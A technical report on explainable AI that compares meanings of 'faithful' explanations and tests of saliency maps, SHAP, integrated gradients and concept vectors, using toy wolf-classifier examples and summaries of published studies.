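# Explaining a model's decisions with concepts and logic, and whether the explanations are faithful

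## Models, explanations and four meanings of "faithful"

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the study of methods for telling people why a machine-learning model produced a given output. Many of these models are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. Because nobody writes down the resulting rules, people can't look them up afterwards.

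People who have to act on a model's output often want its reasons, and sometimes the law requires them. In the United States, a creditor who turns down a loan application must send the applicant an "adverse action notice" with the principal reasons. If a model made the decision, those reasons must be the ones it was actually based on. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) find this requirement in both the regulation and the purposes of the legislation behind it. Researchers call an explanation that meets such a requirement "faithful", but they use the word for at least four different properties, and an explanation can have one of them and lack another.

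### The model and the question

A trained model is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or one row of a table, and returns an output, such as the class "wolf" or a credit decision. The input consists of features, such as the pixels of the photograph or the columns of the table. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) write the model as a function π from the feature space, the set of all possible combinations of feature values, to a set of outputs. Someone who asks "why this output?" picks one input v, with its output π(v), and wants to know what about v led to that output.

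Neural networks compute in layers, and we can split a network in two at any layer. The first part, the encoder g, turns the input x into a list of internal numbers called activations. The second part, the head f, turns the activations into a decision, so the whole network is f(g(x)). In an image classifier, the head is often a single weighted sum, and the encoder does nearly all the computation. Many explanation methods cover only the head and take the activations as given, so a person who misreads the activations will misread the explanation too.

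A model's decision can be explained in three main languages. One is feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its contribution to the output. For an image, these numbers form a heat map over the pixels, called a saliency map. One popular way to compute them uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, object that a heat map shows where a model responds but not what it recognises there. For example, a bright patch below a wolf could mean that the model recognises snow, paws or a shadow.

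Concepts are meant to fill that gap. A concept is a property that a person can name and recognise, such as "striped" or "has wings", used as a unit of explanation. In *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) found that most work on image models treats anything describable in natural language as a concept, while researchers in symbolic AI treat a concept as a logical predicate with relations to other predicates (a head is part of a person, so a visible head implies a person). Because no single pixel is striped, a further function has to compute a score for "striped" from the activations. The explanation then lists the concepts that contributed to the output, often with a weight for each.

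Such a list doesn't show how the concepts combine, such as whether the model needed both snow and trees or whether either would have been enough. A logic formula shows this by joining concepts or features with "and", "or" and "not". *Logic Explained Networks* by Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues (2021) gives the example of a formula that makes "wolf" equivalent to "snow and tree", which would alert a developer to a bias in the training photographs. Anyone can also run a formula on new data and count its errors.

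In all three languages an explanation can be local, covering one input, or global, covering the whole input space. Ciravegna and colleagues show how to combine local formulas into broader ones. One photograph of a face may yield "nose and lips" as the reason for "human", and another photograph taken from behind may yield "feet and hair and ears". Joining the two with "or" gives a rule that covers more inputs. But a local explanation may not hold globally. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) presented LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input, and warned that a feature can matter a great deal there and very little elsewhere.

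Methods also differ in whether the explanation is added after training or built into the model. A post hoc method explains a trained network without changing it. The networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) have the explanation built in. They compute a layer of named concept scores, and the decision depends on the input only through those scores. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that designers who call a model "inherently interpretable" must test that claim just as they would test a post hoc method.

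### A little logic and a toy classifier

A literal is a condition or its negation, such as "snow" or "not snow". An "and" is true when all its parts are true, and an "or" is true when at least one part is true. A truth table lists every combination of true and false for the conditions and gives the formula's value for each. Three conditions make eight rows and thirty make more than a billion, which is one reason people don't check large formulas by listing every case.

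Any truth table with at least one true row can be written in disjunctive normal form, an "or" of "and"s. Each true row becomes an "and" of literals describing that row, and "or" joins the results. The formula is usually longer than necessary, and standard algorithms shorten it. "For all" turns a formula about one case into a statement about every case in some domain, which a single counterexample refutes. An example is "for all photographs, if there is snow and there are trees, the output is 'wolf'".

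The toy classifier in the running example has a real precedent. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to separate wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

In the toy version, an encoder turns a photograph into three concept scores between 0 and 1: c1 for snow, c2 for trees and c3 for pointed ears. The head outputs "wolf" when 2c1 + c2 + c3 is greater than 2, and "not wolf" otherwise. If every score is exactly 0 or 1, there are eight possible cases.

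| Snow (c1) | Trees (c2) | Pointed ears (c3) | 2c1 + c2 + c3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not wolf |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | not wolf |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | not wolf |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | not wolf |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | not wolf |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | wolf |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | wolf |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | wolf |

Each of the three "wolf" rows can be written as an "and", and joining them with "or" gives a formula that simplifies to c1 and (c2 or c3), which means snow together with trees or pointed ears. This formula matches the model on all eight rows, but not always on scores in between. For example, a photograph with a snow score of 0.4 and full scores for trees and ears reaches 2.8, so the model classifies it as "wolf". Rounding 0.4 down to "no snow" and applying the formula gives "not wolf".

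### Uses of the word "faithful"

Researchers use the field's terms inconsistently. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, notes that "faithfulness", "truthfulness" and "fidelity" are often used interchangeably. In *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), fidelity means agreement with the mechanisms inside the model; Jacovi and Goldberg report a narrower use, in which it means how accurately an explanation reproduces the model's decisions. Kumar and Ahuja define a faithful explanation as one that represents the model's internal computation, but they measure faithfulness by comparing outputs. Inferring the computation from the outputs requires an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found underlying much of the literature, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process.

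Shanklin and colleagues think that the various measures of faithfulness share one underlying relation, which the word "faithful" does not fully specify. For explanations that score or select input features, they show that any two of three common measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. This happens because the measures differ in what the explanation is taken to mean, which comparisons are used to test it, or how the results are combined. Their framework covers only measures that compare a model's outputs on different inputs. Explanations that use concepts and formulas also raise the questions of what happens inside the network and whether the concepts are named correctly, which such comparisons cannot settle alone. It is therefore safer to use four separate terms instead of "faithful".

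### Fidelity and proven sufficiency

In this report, fidelity means the share of tested inputs on which the explanation and the model give the same output. Measuring it requires a surrogate, a simpler model that produces outputs from the explanation. A formula can act as its own surrogate.

As an explanation of the toy classifier, the one-word formula "snow" agrees with the classifier on seven of the eight rows and fails on the row with snow alone. Its fidelity is 87.5% if all rows are equally common in the test set, but 100% if every snowy photograph in the test set also contains trees. Fidelity therefore depends on the test set as well as the explanation, and changing the test set can change it a lot.

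Proven sufficiency is a different kind of property, because it rests on a proof about every input in a stated domain. For an input v and a set S of its features, Létoffé and colleagues require that

for all x in the feature space: if x agrees with v on every feature in S, then π(x) = π(v).

A formula guarantees an output if the output stays the same whatever values the other features take. For the toy classifier, with the three scores as features and 0 and 1 as their only values, snow alone does not guarantee "wolf", because one row has snow but a different output. The formula "snow and trees and pointed ears" does guarantee "wolf", but it has lower fidelity than snow alone. It misses two of the wolves, so it agrees with the classifier on only six rows.

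The domain matters as much as the proof, because the proof guarantees nothing about inputs outside it. For a photograph, "all x" would include every possible arrangement of pixels, most of them noise. *FAME* (2026), a method for neural networks, instead uses a perturbation domain, which is a set of altered versions of the input around the original.

### Mechanism match

An explanation has mechanism match when its steps correspond to steps in the network's internal computation. Neither fidelity nor proof establishes this. For example, two networks can share the toy classifier's truth table but compute it differently. The first works out whether there are trees or pointed ears, then combines the answer with snow. The second works out "snow and trees" and "snow and ears" separately, then joins them with "or". The formula c1 and (c2 or c3) provably matches the outputs of both networks on all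 eight rows, but it describes the steps of only the first.

To tell them apart, a researcher has to intervene inside the network. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) requires the explanation and the network to agree on ordinary inputs and also under matching manipulations of their internal variables. In the example, the researcher would find the activation that supposedly stands for "trees or ears", overwrite it with its value from another photograph, and check whether the output changes as the formula predicts.

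Matching a model's predictions is weak evidence that an explanation matches its reasoning, because several different explanations can pass even strict tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They then searched exhaustively for circuits, meaning parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour on their own. They found 85 perfect circuits and, for each, an average of about 536 ways to read its neurons as logic gates consistently with their activations. Most of these roughly 45,500 explanations contradict one another. A network this small is a special case, and exhaustive search is infeasible for large ones. But the same search over the last few layers of a larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros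 from ones, still found 3,209 valid circuits.

### Grounding

An explanation has the fourth property, grounding, when each symbol in it refers to what its name describes. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car with a built-in rule to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. During training, the car gets feedback only on whether it should have stopped. Since both conditions lead to the same action, the network can learn a "red light" symbol that switches on for pedestrians as well, without losing accuracy.

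The car then stops correctly at a crossing full of people, but its explanation cites a red light that isn't there. The explanation has perfect fidelity to the head, because it gives the exact rule the head applies and even follows its steps. The error is in the encoder. It becomes dangerous when the rule changes, for instance to let an emergency vehicle proceed if no pedestrian is in the way, because the "pedestrian" symbol may stay off while people stand on the road. For the same reason, a formal proof that the car always stops when the "pedestrian" symbol is on does not guarantee that it stops for actual pedestrians.

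In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) use "faithful" to mean grounded, which requires the concept scores to recover the true concepts on the task's data. They studied models that translate a finished network's activations into concept scores and then classify from the scores alone. Accuracy remained competitive when the researchers replaced the learned concepts with meaningless random directions, because enough random mixtures of the activations preserve the information in them. Under the simplifying assumptions that the activations lie in a flat subspace and the original classifier is linear, the researchers construct a head that recovers the original predictions exactly from random scores, provided there are at least as many scores as the subspace has dimensions. High task accuracy is therefore not evidence that a score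 labelled "yellow belly" detects yellow bellies.

Good grounding does not guarantee fidelity either. Even if people checked every photograph by hand and found that the score for pointed ears was always right, the formula "pointed ears" would still agree with the toy classifier on only five of the eight rows.

### Plausibility

All of these properties differ from what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility, which is whether an explanation looks right to a person. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, because anyone who already knew how the model reached its output would not need one. They also reject a seemingly more objective test, whether users perform better with explanations than without. Their invented counterexample is a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon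 learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, although the highlighting has no connection to how the model works. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. Language models add to the risk because, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out, their fluent explanations can miss the computations behind the output.

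An explanation can also seem absurd and still be faithful. Ribeiro and colleagues built a classifier that called an animal a wolf because there was snow in the image. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Without explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After seeing which image regions LIME picked out, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow or the background. The group was small, and the experimenters knew the classifier relied on snow because they had built it that way. With an ordinary network nobody knows the true reason, so an odd explanation may mean that either the model or the explanation method is bad.

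## Saliency maps and feature attribution

The students who spotted the snow behind the wolves had seen the image regions that LIME scored highest. LIME is one of several feature attribution methods, each of which computes its scores by a different rule. Much of the dispute about attribution is about people who take a score to measure something that its rule doesn't measure.

### How five methods compute a score

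All the formulas below need a model π whose output is a number, such as the probability of one class.

An input gradient is the slope of the output with respect to one feature, taken at the input v:

score of feature i = ∂π/∂xᵢ at v

The gradient for feature i is the rate at which the output would change if that feature alone increased by a tiny amount. This rate can mislead when the output has levelled off. For example, if an image classifier already assigns "wolf" a probability near 1, removing a little snow from the image may not change the output, even if removing all of it would.

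Integrated gradients get around this by adding up slopes along a path. The user picks a baseline b, an input that stands for the absence of evidence, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line from b to v:

score of feature i = (vᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂π/∂xᵢ(b + t(v − b)) dt

The score for feature i is the part of the difference between π(v) and π(b) that builds up through that feature along that line. The scores of all the features add up to the whole difference.

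Grad-CAM works on regions of an image. A late layer of a convolutional network (a common design for image models) holds many channels, each a coarse grid of activations that records where in the image some pattern appears. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, give the general form for this family of methods:

map = ReLU(Σₖ wₖAₖ)

Here Aₖ is the grid of activations for channel k, wₖ is the channel's weight for the class, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In Grad-CAM, the weight is the average gradient of the class score over the channel's grid. A high value in the map indicates that the activations there raise the class score, as far as average gradients can measure this. The grid is often only 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 cells for a 224 by 224 pixel image, so software has to enlarge it to match the image. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign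 Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), where each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, the maps locate the hand but can't separate the edges of the fingers.

LIME makes altered copies of the input, for instance by hiding some regions of a photograph, and records the model's output on each. It then fits a weighted sum of the features to those outputs, counting copies more heavily the more they resemble the original. A feature's score is its coefficient in the weighted sum that best matches the model near this input.

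SHAP computes Shapley values with the features as the players. This takes a "characteristic function", a rule that gives every set of players a worth. In SHAP, the worth val(S) of a set S of features is the expected output when those features keep their values from v and the others vary. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] × [val(S ∪ {i}) − val(S)]

where m is the number of features and the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i. The score therefore asserts that if someone revealed the features one at a time in random order, learning feature i would shift the expected output by this much on average. The number of sets doubles with every added feature, so the SHAP software usually estimates the sum.

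### Scores for the toy classifier

We can compute SHAP values by hand for the toy wolf classifier, using its three concept scores as the features. The output is 1 for "wolf" and 0 for "not wolf". The photograph has snow, trees and pointed ears, and we assume that all eight combinations of 0 and 1 for the concept scores are equally likely.

| Concepts held at 1 | Expected output |
|---|---|
| none | 3/8 |
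| snow | 3/4 |
| trees | 1/2 |
| ears | 1/2 |
| snow and trees | 1 |
| snow and ears | 1 |
| trees and ears | 1/2 |
| all three | 1 |

With three features, the weights in the formula are 1/3 when no other feature comes first, 1/6 for each single predecessor and 1/3 when both others come first. For snow this gives

1/3 × 3/8 + 1/6 × 1/2 + 1/6 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 11/24

and for trees

1/3 × 1/8 + 1/6 × 1/4 + 1/6 × 0 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/12.

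By symmetry, pointed ears also get 1/12. The three scores add up to 5/8, which is the output (1) minus the average output (3/8).

Ranking snow first is sensible, since no photograph counts as a wolf without it. But the classifier computes "snow and (trees or ears)", and nobody could infer the "or" from the scores 11/24, 1/12 and 1/12. The model −1/4 + (11/12)c1 + (1/6)c2 + (1/6)c3, in which each concept adds a fixed amount, has the same average output and the same three scores at this input. The scores therefore don't determine whether the photograph would still count as a wolf without the trees.

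Feature scores can hide how a model combines its features, even when there are only two. At the input (1,1), SHAP gives each feature a score of 3/8 for "x and y" and 1/8 for "x or y". In both cases the user sees two equal positive scores, although "and" requires both features to be 1 and "or" requires only one. The scores differ in size because the average output is 1/4 for "and" and 3/4 for "or", but software often rescales a heat map before drawing it, which removes this difference.

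Gradients don't show how the classifier combines the concepts either. The toy classifier compares 2c1 + c2 + c3 with a threshold of 2, and the gradients of that sum are 2, 1 and 1 everywhere. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zeros are also 2, 1 and 1. With a threshold of 0.5, any one concept would be enough for "wolf", and with a threshold of 3.5, the classifier would need all three, but the scores would be the same.

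### Randomising the network

The scores are still correct by their own formulas. Researchers have also asked whether the scores on a real network reflect what the network uses, but they have no ground truth to check against. Many datasets include human-drawn outlines of the object in each picture, but *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that these show where the object is, not what evidence the model relied on. If a classifier identifies wolves by the snow around them, a faithful map will highlight the snow and be rated poorly for missing the wolf.

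In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two checks that don't require knowing the correct map. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. A map that hardly changes when the network has lost everything it learned can't help anyone debug what the network learned. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training data and trained a network to memorise them, reaching more than 95% accuracy on the training set. This network's maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

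Gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using a trained model. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible in the maps after several blocks of layers were randomised, but the signs of the scores scrambled almost at once, and the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero.

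Later work has cast doubt on using the sanity checks to choose between methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed in its experiments, which used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, cite a re-test in which integrated gradients pass outright if the signs of the attributions are kept. They also proved that random noise gets an almost ideal result on the usual similarity measure, because two noise maps have nothing in common. A method can therefore appear sensitive to the model's weights just because its maps are noisy.

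Binder and colleagues also found a problem with the randomising. If the lower layers of a network ignore a stretch of plain lake surface, no change to the upper layers can make the network respond to it, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after the upper layers are randomised. In ResNet-34, an image network with connections that skip over layers, even the class scores before and after randomising some layers remained correlated. Guided backpropagation had failed the 2018 checks, but when the researchers blurred image patches in the order given by each map, it predicted the effect on the output much better than the plain gradient did.

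A saliency map that stays the same after every weight in the model has been randomized is useless for debugging. But passing this randomization check is weak evidence that a map is faithful, and the amount of change is a poor basis for ranking methods. Researchers still use the check as a minimum requirement. In the Bangla sign language study, for example, the Grad-CAM maps became nearly uniform once the upper layers were randomized.

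### Removing what the map highlights

Another common test is to delete the highest-scoring pixels and measure how much the model's confidence falls, or to start from a blurred image and restore those pixels first. The test measures the model's own behaviour, so it needs no human outlines. However, images with holes are unlike the training data, and the holes themselves may change the model's output. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) lists other choices that affect the result, such as the size of the deleted patches, what replaces them, and whether the tester measures confidence in the predicted class or the correct one. One benchmark addresses the problem of holes by retraining the model on the altered images, and several attribution methods did about as well as random rankings on it.

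The scoring rules can also give high scores to maps that contain no information, as Domeniconi and colleagues found when they tested popular ones. Average Drop measures how much confidence the model loses when only the highlighted part of the image is kept, so a map that highlights everything gets a perfect score. A map with the value 0.5 at every pixel except two also scored about as well as real methods, both on Average Drop and on a composite rule meant to penalise such tricks.

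To find out which rules to trust, the researchers made images of small geometric shapes on busy backgrounds, using the same range of backgrounds for every shape. Their networks reached about 99% accuracy on new backgrounds, so they could reasonably assume that the networks were relying on the shape. Average Drop agreed least with the known answers of all the rules tested. Rules that delete pixels in order of importance and blend the gaps into their surroundings agreed much better.

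### Tests with a planted answer

A researcher who builds a model by hand knows exactly what it uses. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small networks that each have one known behaviour. They then switched inputs to a reference value, usually zero, to derive the scores that a good attribution method should give.

Attribution methods pass a fair number of these tests. On networks that compute a weighted sum, every method's scores were within 0.005 of the expected scores. Integrated gradients also matched the expected scores exactly on networks that compute "and" and "or". But as the toy example showed, a reader can't tell from correct scores that a network computes an "or".

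The methods also did well on a more realistic image task. Lee and colleagues trained convolutional networks on pictures of objects pasted onto textures. When every object appeared equally often on every texture, gradient-based methods placed about 95% of their scores inside the object. When some objects tended to appear on particular textures, so that a network could use the background as a shortcut, the share fell to about half. The maps therefore distinguished networks trained with the shortcut from those trained without it. For a vision transformer, another type of image network, only about 70% of the scores fell inside the object even with balanced data. The experiment wasn't designed to produce this result, so either the methods or the network itself could be responsible.

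In one network written by hand, some inputs cancel others, much as a normal temperature means little if the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug. The cancellation drives the gradients inside the network to zero, so gradient-based methods assign zero importance to both the cancelling and the cancelled inputs. On the same network, a program that estimates Shapley values by sampling orderings of the features had an error of 0.055, while one that fits a weighted sum had an error of 0.470. A reported SHAP result is therefore incomplete without the name of the program. The same benchmark exposed a mistake in a popular software library, which normalised DeepLIFT scores at the wrong point. Correcting it reduced the error from about 63 to zero.

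Language models were harder. The researchers trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to give a fixed reply whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt, then measured how much of the total attribution score fell on that word.

| Method | Share on the trigger word, reliable version | Share, less reliable version |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting one token at a time | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Shapley values by sampling | 0.67 | 0.06 |
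| LIME | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Shapley values by a fitted sum | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.04 | −0.01 |

Integrated gradients probably perform poorly because they need points halfway between two words, where no real words exist. The simplest method did best, but this task suits it because deleting a single word is enough to stop the behaviour. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a similar protocol for text classifiers with a useful safeguard. The tester plants shortcut words in the training data, then checks that the trained model uses them before judging any attribution method.

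Researchers can test attribution scores in an ordinary model by intervening on its components and comparing the effects with the scores. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) did this by raising or lowering the activations of 116 internal components of a model. SHAP and integrated gradients were somewhat able to identify the components that mattered most, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.28 between score and effect. They did not detectably predict whether a component would push the output up or down.

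In the best-known success story for attribution, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) noticed a photographer's watermark in an attribution map from a classifier of horses and cars, then found that the watermark occurred with only one of the classes. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that this episode helped spread an unjustified belief that high scores mark features that are informative for the task. According to the paper, the scores mainly reflect how salient a feature is. If so, a conspicuous watermark could score highly whether or not it helped to predict the class, and a developer would need a separate test to find out whether it did.

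### Impossibility theorems

Some of these failures have a mathematical cause. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output π(v) minus the average output over some set of baseline inputs. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the same score it would get in a model made of its function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

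The theorems are about small changes to one feature, such as a rejected loan applicant improving a credit score. Suppose a model has a single feature, the input is 0.1, and the baseline inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1. Completeness requires the feature's attribution score to equal the output at 0.1 minus the average output over the baseline. Whether the model's curve rises, falls or stays flat near 0.1, changing the curve further away can give the average, and therefore the attribution score, any value. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because a model with many features may still depend on only one of them.

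It follows that a rising model and a falling model can share the same score. Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user as someone who must decide between two such behaviours from the score alone, and they measure success in the worst case. "Sensitivity" is the guaranteed chance of detecting the second behaviour when it is present, and "specificity" is the guaranteed chance of not reporting it when the first is present. For every complete and linear method and every decision rule,

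specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin and ignoring the model gives exactly 1 − sensitivity.

The proof assumes that the model could be any function in a rich class that includes piecewise linear functions, and that some baseline inputs lie outside the neighbourhood. Ordinary neural networks meet the first condition, but linear models don't, and attribution works for them. The theorem also doesn't apply to the plain gradient when the change is small enough, because the gradient doesn't depend on distant inputs.

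A worst-case theorem doesn't show whether trained networks ever behave this badly, so the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether attributions could be used to predict if raising a feature would help and if the output was sensitive to that feature, for changes of up to 10% of the feature's range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing almost everywhere. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image result is less informative about ordinary use because the test scored single pixels, while people read heat maps by region.

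The results on tabular data are harder to dismiss, since people do use SHAP to judge whether a feature affects a model's output. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that interpreted Shapley values close to zero as meaning that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured survival benefit. In general this doesn't follow. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest changing the feature and running the model again instead. For a ten-pixel watermark and a model whose output can't change faster than its input, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the cases where the model is sensitive to the watermark, with no false alarms.

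*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) showed that one score per feature can't represent even extremely simple functions if a single group of features is correlated. It also proved that scores for whole groups of features can represent them, which gives a reason to score regions or concepts instead of pixels.

### A decisive feature with a score of zero

Létoffé and colleagues show with a two-feature model that SHAP may not even identify the features that determine a model's output for a given input, a question the theorems leave open.

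| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the input (1,1) the output is 1, and x1 alone fixes it. As long as x1 is 1, changing x2 does nothing.

With all four rows equally likely, the average output is 3/4. Holding x1 at 1 makes the expected output 1, holding x2 at 1 makes it 5/4, and holding both makes it 1. Each feature comes first in half of the orderings, so the SHAP scores are

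x1: 1/2 × (1 − 3/4) + 1/2 × (1 − 5/4) = 1/8 − 1/8 = 0

x2: 1/2 × (5/4 − 3/4) + 1/2 × (1 − 1) = 1/4.

The feature that fixes the output gets nothing, and the one that makes no difference while x1 is 1 gets 0.25.

Other models have the same defect as this example. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, had already argued from a small decision tree that Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, gave a family of such models. If the outputs in the first two rows are 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α, then x1 gets a SHAP score of 0 and x2 gets α, which can be arbitrarily large. They also built smooth models with the same defect, so it doesn't depend on sudden jumps in the output.

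A defender of SHAP can reply that the scores correctly divide the difference between this output and the average output among the features, which is a different task from finding which features are sufficient to fix the output. By completeness, the Shapley values sum to that difference, here 1 − 3/4 = 1/4. Learning that x2 is 1 raises the expected output. Learning that x1 is 1 raises it by 1/4 if x2 is still unknown and lowers it by 1/4 if x2 is already known, so the two effects cancel.

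The arithmetic supports this reply, and so does the way the scores depend on the population of inputs. Suppose x1 is still 1 half the time. If x2 is 1 in 60% of inputs, the score of x1 becomes −0.05, and if x2 is 1 in 40% of inputs, it becomes +0.05. The model and the input being explained haven't changed, so the scores can't describe those two alone.

But this reply justifies only the formula, not how people use it. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, note that in the literature behind SHAP, a score of 0 means that a feature makes no contribution. In the example, x1 has a score of 0, yet changing its value to 0 raises the output from 1 to 3/2. An applicant who wants to know which facts settled a decision needs to know which facts were sufficient for it, and SHAP can't reliably identify them.

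### Changing the game

Marques-Silva and colleagues don't blame the Shapley value. They blame the characteristic function, because an expected output takes in rows that have no bearing on the case, such as the −1/2 at (0,0). Their repair keeps Shapley's formula and replaces the worth of a set with a yes-or-no test:

val(S) = 1 if holding the features in S at their values guarantees the output, and 0 otherwise.

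This is the proven sufficiency of the previous section. A feature now gets credit only in orderings where it is critical, meaning that the features before it don't guarantee the output but adding it does. In the two-feature example, x1 is critical in both orderings and x2 in neither, so the corrected scores are 1 and 0. The idea comes from the study of voting power, where Shapley and Shubik used a similar rule in 1954 to credit the voter who turns a losing coalition into a winning one. The new function also works for classes that aren't numbers, such as "wolf" and "husky", which have no expected value.

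An abductive explanation is a sufficient set of features that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. A feature is irrelevant if it belongs to no abductive explanation. Such a feature is never critical, so its corrected score is always 0. Its estimated score is also 0, because the software estimates scores by drawing random orderings and counting how often each feature is critical.

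Checking sufficiency is the difficult part, because a proof over all possible inputs can take far too long for a large network. Marques-Silva and colleagues' program, nuSHAP, therefore checks a sample of inputs, such as the training data. It treats a set of features as sufficient if no input in the sample agrees with v on those features and gets a different output. They acknowledge that the result is accurate for the data but not necessarily for the model. This is a serious limitation when there are many features. Few sampled images may share even a handful of pixel values with v, so a small set of pixels can pass because the sample contains no counterexample, even if it isn't sufficient for the model.

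Létoffé and colleagues measured the overlap between the five top-ranked features from SHAP and nuSHAP on eleven datasets, on a scale from 0 to 1. They report "essentially no correlation". That fits the images of handwritten digits, where the average overlap was 0.00, but it is too strong for the small datasets, where it reached 0.84. The differences show that the choice of characteristic function matters in practice, but not which ranking is better, since the two programs measure different things.

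Corrected scores don't show the logic of a decision either. For the toy classifier at (1,1,1), they are 2/3 for snow and 1/6 each for trees and ears. A classifier that computed "snow or (trees and ears)" would get the same three scores, even though, unlike the toy classifier, it would call a photograph with snow alone a wolf. The SHAP scores for "x and y" and "x or y" at (1,1) at least differ in size, but the corrected scores are 1/2 and 1/2 for both.

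## Concepts found inside a trained network

The SHAP calculation for snow, trees and pointed ears started from a score for each concept, but an ordinary network doesn't provide these scores. A late layer holds hundreds or thousands of unlabeled activations. To find concepts in them, researchers either collect examples of a concept they have already chosen and search the activations for it, or let an algorithm group the activations and then try to name the groups. Both methods usually produce a concept vector, which is a direction in activation space that represents the concept.

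### Fitting a concept vector

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) presented TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors", the best-known method for concepts chosen in advance. To study the concept "striped", a user collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, runs both through the network and records the activations at one layer. The user then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets by comparing a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. The classifier's weights form the concept vector v. The method does not change the network or require labels for "striped" in its training data. In one test, 30 pictures per concept from an image search were enough to show that "arms" mattered more to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts tried.

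TCAV then measures how the output for a class k responds to a tiny step along v. If g(x) stands for the activations and fₖ for the rest of the network up to the score for class k, the sensitivity for input x is

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [fₖ(g(x) + εv) − fₖ(g(x))] / ε = ∇fₖ(g(x)) · v

This is the gradient of the previous section, taken along a concept vector instead of along a single feature. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images with a positive sensitivity:

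TCAV score = (number of images x of class k with S(x) > 0) / (number of images of class k)

A score of 0.9 for "striped" and "zebra" means that a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra output, by any amount, on 90% of the zebra photographs.

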